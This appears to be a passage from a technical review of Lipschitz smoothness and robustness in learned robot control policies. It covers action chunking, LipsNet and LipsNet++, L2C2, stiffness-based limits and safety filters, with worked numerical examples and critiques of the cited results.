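Simchowitz and colleagues tested several learning methods on one of the tasks they had designed to be hard. When they trained an ordinary network on squared error, its error in operation rose during training even though its error on held-out expert data fell. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, did better, and it improved further when it executed 4 or 8 actions in a row before observing again (action chunking). Random actions beat all the learned policies over long runs because the system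 is stable by itself. Since the task was designed to be hard, the results don't show how often ordinary robots meet this problem.

If the system is unstable without control and has enough state variables, errors can grow exponentially under every policy, including policies with memory. A smooth copy of the expert avoids this growth if the recordings cover the area around the expert's usual path well enough.

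Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long action chunks keep a learned policy stable if the system is stable without control. Chunking resembles Sontag's rule of holding an action for a minimum time, and false observations affect both in similar ways. A false reading during a chunk has no effect, but one at the start affects every action in the chunk. On a plant whose state grows by half at every step, like the one in section 7, a chunk of eight actions lets an initial error of ε grow to about 26ε before the policy can correct it.

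## Bounds that vary with the state or the direction of error

The robust policy of section 8 keeps its action constant within 0.03 of each of two states and switches from +1 to −1 across the 0.04 gap between those regions. Its global Lipschitz constant is 50, so a global bound allows an error of 0.03 to change the action by 1.5. At either state, however, an error of that size does not change the action. Several methods are designed to make a policy smooth where that is harmless and steep where the task requires it.

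*Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) applies the local Lipschitz constant of section 1 to any chosen set of inputs. If the set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), this constant equals the steepest slope in the set. An earlier paper omitted the convexity condition, although its proof relied on it. In the example, the two flat stretches together do not form a convex set. The policy has zero slope throughout both, yet the actions at their nearest ends differ by 2 over a distance of 0.04. Limiting the slope at individual states therefore proves little until somebody checks the states in between.

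### LipsNet and its learned steepness

Song and colleagues published LipsNet in 2023. It computes the action from an ordinary network f as

u = K(x) × f(x) / (‖J(x)‖ + c).

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its spectral norm ‖J(x)‖ is the steepness of f at the observation x. Dividing by this norm brings the network's steepness to about 1, and multiplying by K(x) then brings it to about K(x). The small constant c prevents division by zero. K is either one trained number for the whole network or the output of a second network that takes the observation as input. Training penalizes large values of K, so K(x) should grow only where a steeper policy earns more reward.

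If f uses ReLU activations, it divides its input space into regions and is linear inside each one. J is therefore constant within a region, so if K is a single number, the formula guarantees that the slope of u there is at most K. *GraN-GAN* (2022) applies a similar normalization to the networks that judge generated images and claims only this piecewise guarantee. For steps that cross between regions, it relies on measurements, which found no unusually steep changes.

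A policy needs more than that, because its action can jump at the border between two regions. Suppose f(x) = 1 + x for negative x and 1 + 2x for positive x, with K = 1 and c negligible. The formula gives 1 + x on the left and 0.5 + x on the right. Both pieces have slope 1, as intended, but the output drops from 1 to 0.5 at x = 0. Rescaling has turned a network with a Lipschitz constant of 2 into one with no finite Lipschitz constant.

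Smooth activations turn the jump into a steep ramp. If the slope of f rises from 1 to 2 over a distance of 0.01, the output falls by about 0.5, which is a slope of about −50. A state-dependent K adds more slope. Where f/‖J‖ is 3, a rise in K from 0.5 to 1.5 over a distance of 0.1 raises the output by 3, so the slope is about 30 even though K never exceeds 1.5.

K(x) is a target for the steepness at one point, so it can't serve as a certified bound on the action at neighbouring points. The formula alone therefore doesn't, in general, support Song and colleagues' statement that the rescaling makes LipsNet Lipschitz continuous, or Kwak and Hwang's description of it as enforcing both global and local continuity.

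LipsNet reduces oscillation. Song and colleagues report significantly smoother actions than an ordinary network and better resistance to noise, and LipsNet was one of the two methods in the combination that did best in the benchmark of Christmann and colleagues (section 4). However, it is sensitive to the initial value of K. *POISE* (2026), which proposes a penalty on the value network, ran LipsNet with the TD3 algorithm and had to start K at 1, because starting at 50 saturated the tanh that produces the final action. For example, if f/‖J‖ is 0.1, K = 50 makes the input to the tanh 5, where its slope is about 0.0002, so training has almost no gradient.

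Adding the *POISE* penalty lowered LipsNet's oscillation score by a further factor of 1.2 to 4.3, so K(x) had left a good deal of oscillation in place. The return rose on the lunar-landing task, but on Hopper and Walker removing some of that oscillation lowered it.

LipsNet also has to compute a Jacobian for every action. Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider such networks ill-suited to real-time control on a robot's small onboard computer.

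### A filter in front of the policy

The 2025 successor, LipsNet++, handles noise and steepness separately. A filter layer splits recent observations into frequencies and multiplies each by a trained factor, which suppresses the frequencies that carry mostly noise. A controller layer then computes the action, and training penalizes that layer's Jacobian. Song and colleagues report that, in simulation and on a small real vehicle, LipsNet++ had the best noise robustness and smoothness of the methods they compared. In the *POISE* runs, where LipsNet++ received the last five observations, the added penalty still lowered its oscillation score by a factor of 1.1 to 13.

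*FlipNet*, a network with the same two parts, comes with a proof that the Jacobian norm approximates the Lipschitz constant. This approximation can be too low, so penalizing the Jacobian does not certify a bound, and neither does the gradient penalty of section 3.

The filter helps less against a deliberate error than against noise. For example, averaging the last five readings reduces the standard deviation of independent random errors from σ to 0.45σ, and it reduces errors that alternate between +ε and −ε to ε/5. A constant error of ε passes through at full size. Any filter that lets the robot notice a slow change in its true position also lets a slow false change through, so an attacker can introduce errors that change slowly.

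### L2C2's local regions

Kobayashi's *L2C2*, whose penalty bases its shifted states on the distance the system moves in one step (section 4), starts from a stricter requirement that sets a separate limit for every state. In a region around each state s, the steepness of the policy must not exceed K_s. The region is a box centred on s, with the next state at one corner. K_s should be small where smoothness helps and large where a small change of state calls for a jump in the action.

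Nobody could choose all those limits by hand, and checking them would require finding the steepest pair of points in every box. Kobayashi therefore replaces the maximum with an average over random points, and the limits with one penalty weight for all states. He argues that the limits then adjust themselves during training. In his account, the return outweighs the penalty where the policy still performs poorly, so the policy can become steep there, and the penalty dominates where the policy already performs well. This is plausible, but it gives no value of K_s that an engineer could use.

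Kobayashi criticises the temporal term of CAPS as well as its random shifts (section 4). The temporal term ties each action to the next along the whole trajectory, which pulls the policy towards a constant action. L2C2 weakens this effect by giving distant points less weight. With the published settings, the weight is 1 at s, 0.09 a tenth of the way to the edge of the box, 0.02 halfway and 0.01 at the next state.

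The tests covered four simulated tasks with 18 training runs each and small random errors in the observations.

| Task | Return: no penalty | Return: CAPS | Return: L2C2 | Action change: no penalty | Action change: CAPS | Action change: L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 650 | 240 | 694 | 0.084 | 0.026 | 0.075 |
| Reacher | 14.7 | −1.6 | 15.4 | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.096 |
| Hopper | 1562 | 762 | 2092 | 0.157 | 0.004 | 0.174 |
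| Ant | 2724 | 911 | 2763 | 0.635 | 0.002 | 0.531 |

CAPS produced almost constant actions on three of the four tasks, as the criticism predicts. But Kobayashi used one set of CAPS weights, taken from its official code, for all the tasks. The original CAPS experiments used weights tuned for each task, and in them CAPS raised the return on Ant. The table is therefore better evidence that CAPS needs tuning than that it inevitably makes actions nearly constant.

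L2C2 kept the return but reduced the action change only modestly, by 11% to 27% on three tasks, and increased it on Hopper. Kobayashi and Yamanaka, who redesigned L2C2 because it smoothed so little (section 4), suspected that its earlier success came indirectly, from a second penalty that smooths the value network. The 2022 results don't support that, because the action changes were as low or lower when Kobayashi removed the value penalty (0.075, 0.095, 0.141 and 0.521).

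L2C2 never shifts a measurement that stays constant (section 4), and it shifts a slowly changing one very little. A pendulum that is nearly at rest might move 0.001 radians in a step, so the box reaches only 0.001 in each direction, however inaccurate the sensor is. Kobayashi trained on noisy observations, which widens the box. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, two successive readings of a motionless pendulum typically differ by about 0.01. L2C2 therefore covers sensor errors at rest roughly to the extent that training included them. Kobayashi notes that an adversary could search each box for its worst point, which would take more computation, but the search would still cover only the boxes met in training.

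### Limits derived from a robot's stiffness

A single bound L also applies equally to every direction of error. He and Nakamura wanted a humanoid robot to yield when something pushes its hand but hold its height firmly, which requires different limits for different directions.

Their policy sends target joint positions to a servo, a simple controller that applies a torque proportional to the distance between target and joint. When a push displaces a joint, the servo resists, but the policy also sees the displacement and moves the target. The stiffness that the person pushing feels combines both effects:

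K_eq = K_p (I − αJ),

where K_p is the servo's stiffness, α scales the policy's output and J is the policy's Jacobian with respect to the joint positions.

For one joint with K_p = 100 newton-metres per radian and α = 0.25 (the value in the paper), a policy with slope J = 0 gives a stiffness of 100. With J = 2, the target follows the displaced joint halfway, so the stiffness is 50, and with J = −2 it is 150. An ordinary Lipschitz limit of 2 therefore permits any stiffness from 50 to 150, and lowering the limit only moves the stiffness towards the servo's own 100. Making the joint much softer than that requires a large positive slope. He and Nakamura found that 2 was already close to the lowest uniform limit at which their robot remained stable.

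They start from a maximum stiffness for the robot's centre of mass or its hand, convert it to a matrix limit K_max on the joints, and penalize the policy during training when

‖M⁻¹ K_p (I − αJ)‖ > 1, where MMᵀ = K_max.

This condition does not impose the intended limit. For a single joint, M is √K_max, so the penalty starts once the stiffness exceeds √K_max. A designer who sets the maximum stiffness to 100 therefore gets a penalty on any stiffness above 10. Multiplying the stiffness matrix by M⁻¹ on the left and by the transpose of M⁻¹ on the right would correct this.

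In simulation, the penalty changed the robot's behaviour in the desired direction. Under a constant downward force of 40 newtons, a hand with a limit of 1,000 newtons per metre had a stiffness of about 1,000, and a hand with a limit of 200 had a stiffness of about 400. The second hand was much softer, but its stiffness was still about twice its limit, so the limit is only a training target. He and Nakamura call the constraint soft.

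For walking, He and Nakamura compared a baseline without a limit, a uniform limit of 2 and three settings of the stiffness limit in 1,024 simulated environments. Action jitter, in units of 10⁴, was 4.13 for the baseline, 3.52 for the uniform limit and 3.03 to 3.19 for the stiffness limits. Joint-velocity jitter, in units of 10⁵, rose from 1.68 for the baseline to between 1.84 and 2.03. They write that the stiffness limits used more energy than the uniform limit, but the averages they report are slightly lower (4.77 to 4.99 joules against 5.09), and the difference is meaningless given standard deviations of 3 to 5 joules.

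On a real Unitree G1, the robot's hand settled 1.2 seconds after a 2.5 kg weight tied to it was dropped, compared with 2.4 seconds for the baseline. When the robot stepped on soft pads, its gyroscope readings fluctuated about half as much. The hardware tests did not include the uniform limit, so they can't show that the direction-dependent limit caused the gain.

The penalty covers only joint positions at one time step. The policy also reads velocities, other sensors and five steps of history, and the penalty does not limit its response to errors in any of these. Even for joint positions, the harm from a false reading depends on whether the servo receives it too. In the one-joint example with J = 0, a false reading of 0.01 radians changes nothing if it reaches only the policy, but changes the torque by 1 newton-metre if the servo uses the same faulty sensor. With J = 2, the torque changes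 by 0.5 newton-metres in either case. Comparing the two policies by a bound on the policy alone would therefore favour J = 0, although J = 2 gives the smaller torque error when the sensor feeds both the policy and the servo.

### Safety filters read the sensor too

The same difficulty arises with a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any unsafe one with the nearest safe action. The filter can make abrupt corrections near a boundary while the policy stays smooth, but it chooses them from the observation, so the bound should include the filter's response to a false reading.

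Suppose a cart at position x moves towards a wall at x = 1 and chooses a new speed every 0.1 seconds. The policy always proposes 1 m/s, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. A filter caps this speed at 10 × (1 − x), which brings the cart to the wall without crossing it. If the cart is at 0.95 but the sensor reports 0.90, the filter allows 1 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, and the cart travels 0.1 m, ending 5 cm past the wall. The policy and filter together have a Lipschitz constant of 10, which comes entirely from the filter.

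In general, let F be the filter's largest response to a change in the observation when the proposed action stays fixed, and G its largest response to a change in the proposed action. Then the combination has the Lipschitz bound

F + G × L.

If the safe actions form a convex set and the filter picks the nearest one, G is at most 1, so the filter never amplifies the policy's own errors. F can still be very large, because when the action has little influence on the distance to the danger, a small change in the reading requires a large correction. When an obstacle lies straight ahead, with safe directions to the left and right, the nearest safe action jumps from one side to the other and F is infinite. The filter then makes the abrupt choice described in section 8, instead of the policy.

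A filter's safety does not depend on a small F. If the sensor error is at most ε = 0.05, the filter can limit the speed to 10 × (1 − ε − x), using the reading for x. The true position is never more than ε beyond the reading, so the cart never crosses the wall, whatever the policy proposes. False readings can still change the speed by up to 0.5 m/s, and the cart may stop up to 10 cm short. This certificate covers the position instead of the action and needs no Lipschitz bound on the policy, but it requires a correct ε and an action that is safe for every state within ε of the reading.

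### What a local certificate would have to compute

When a controller receives an observation, the true state lies in the ball of radius ε around it. Because this ball is convex, an upper limit on the policy's slope over the whole ball is enough to certify the action, unlike the slope at the observation alone (section 5).

One way to cover the whole ball is to limit how fast the slope itself can change. If the Jacobian changes by at most H per unit of distance, then the action changes by at most

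‖J‖ε + Hε²/2.

For the policy u = −tanh(2x) at x = 1, the slope has size 0.14, and H, the bound on how fast the slope changes, is 3.08. With an observation error of up to ε = 0.1, the formula |u′(x)|ε + Hε²/2 limits the change in action to 0.030, while the global Lipschitz bound of 2 allows 0.2. The true worst case is 0.017. *Local Lipschitz Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives local upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of feedforward networks and their gradients, both of which the formula needs. The formula does not work for ReLU networks because their slope changes instantly.

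For LipsNet, an engineer could apply the range calculation of section 4 to f, ‖J‖ and K separately. In the example with the jump, f might lie between 0.9 and 1.1 near x = 0, and ‖J‖ between 1 and 2. With K = 1, the output lies between 0.45 and 1.1, a range that includes the jump. This takes more computation than it would for an ordinary network, because the Jacobian needs a range too. LipsNet++ is easier to bound globally. The largest factor in its filter, times the product bound of its controller layers, limits its response to an error in the whole window of observations, but this limit does not vary with the state.

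Training with L2C2 or the stiffness penalty produces an ordinary network, so the range calculation applies to it as it does to any other. This training may make the ranges narrower, but the only way to know is to compute them.

A bound that depends on the direction of the error can be guaranteed by construction. If a network g has a proven Lipschitz bound of 1, as a Sandwich network does, and W is a diagonal matrix chosen by the designer, then an error v in the observation x changes the action of the policy g(Wx) by at most ‖Wv‖. For example, if a joint sensor is accurate to 0.001 and a tilt sensor to 0.1, weights of 50 and 1, respectively, limit the change in action to about 0.11. A uniform bound of 50 would allow a change of 5, which does not constrain an action between −1 and 1.

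A policy whose response varies over time can also have an exact bound at every step. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) trains policies that are linear in the observation, with coefficients that change over time. Penalizing the Jacobian of an ordinary network nearly doubled the number of training iterations and made each one about 1.5 times slower. The linear policies learned fastest of all the methods and added little computation. If the coefficients depend only on the time step, as they can when a robot follows a recorded motion, the spectral norm of each coefficient matrix is the exact Lipschitz constant for that step, and an engineer can calculate every constant before the robot moves. If the coefficients also depend on the measured state, a false reading changes them too, and their variation adds slope, as the variation of K(x) does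 in LipsNet.
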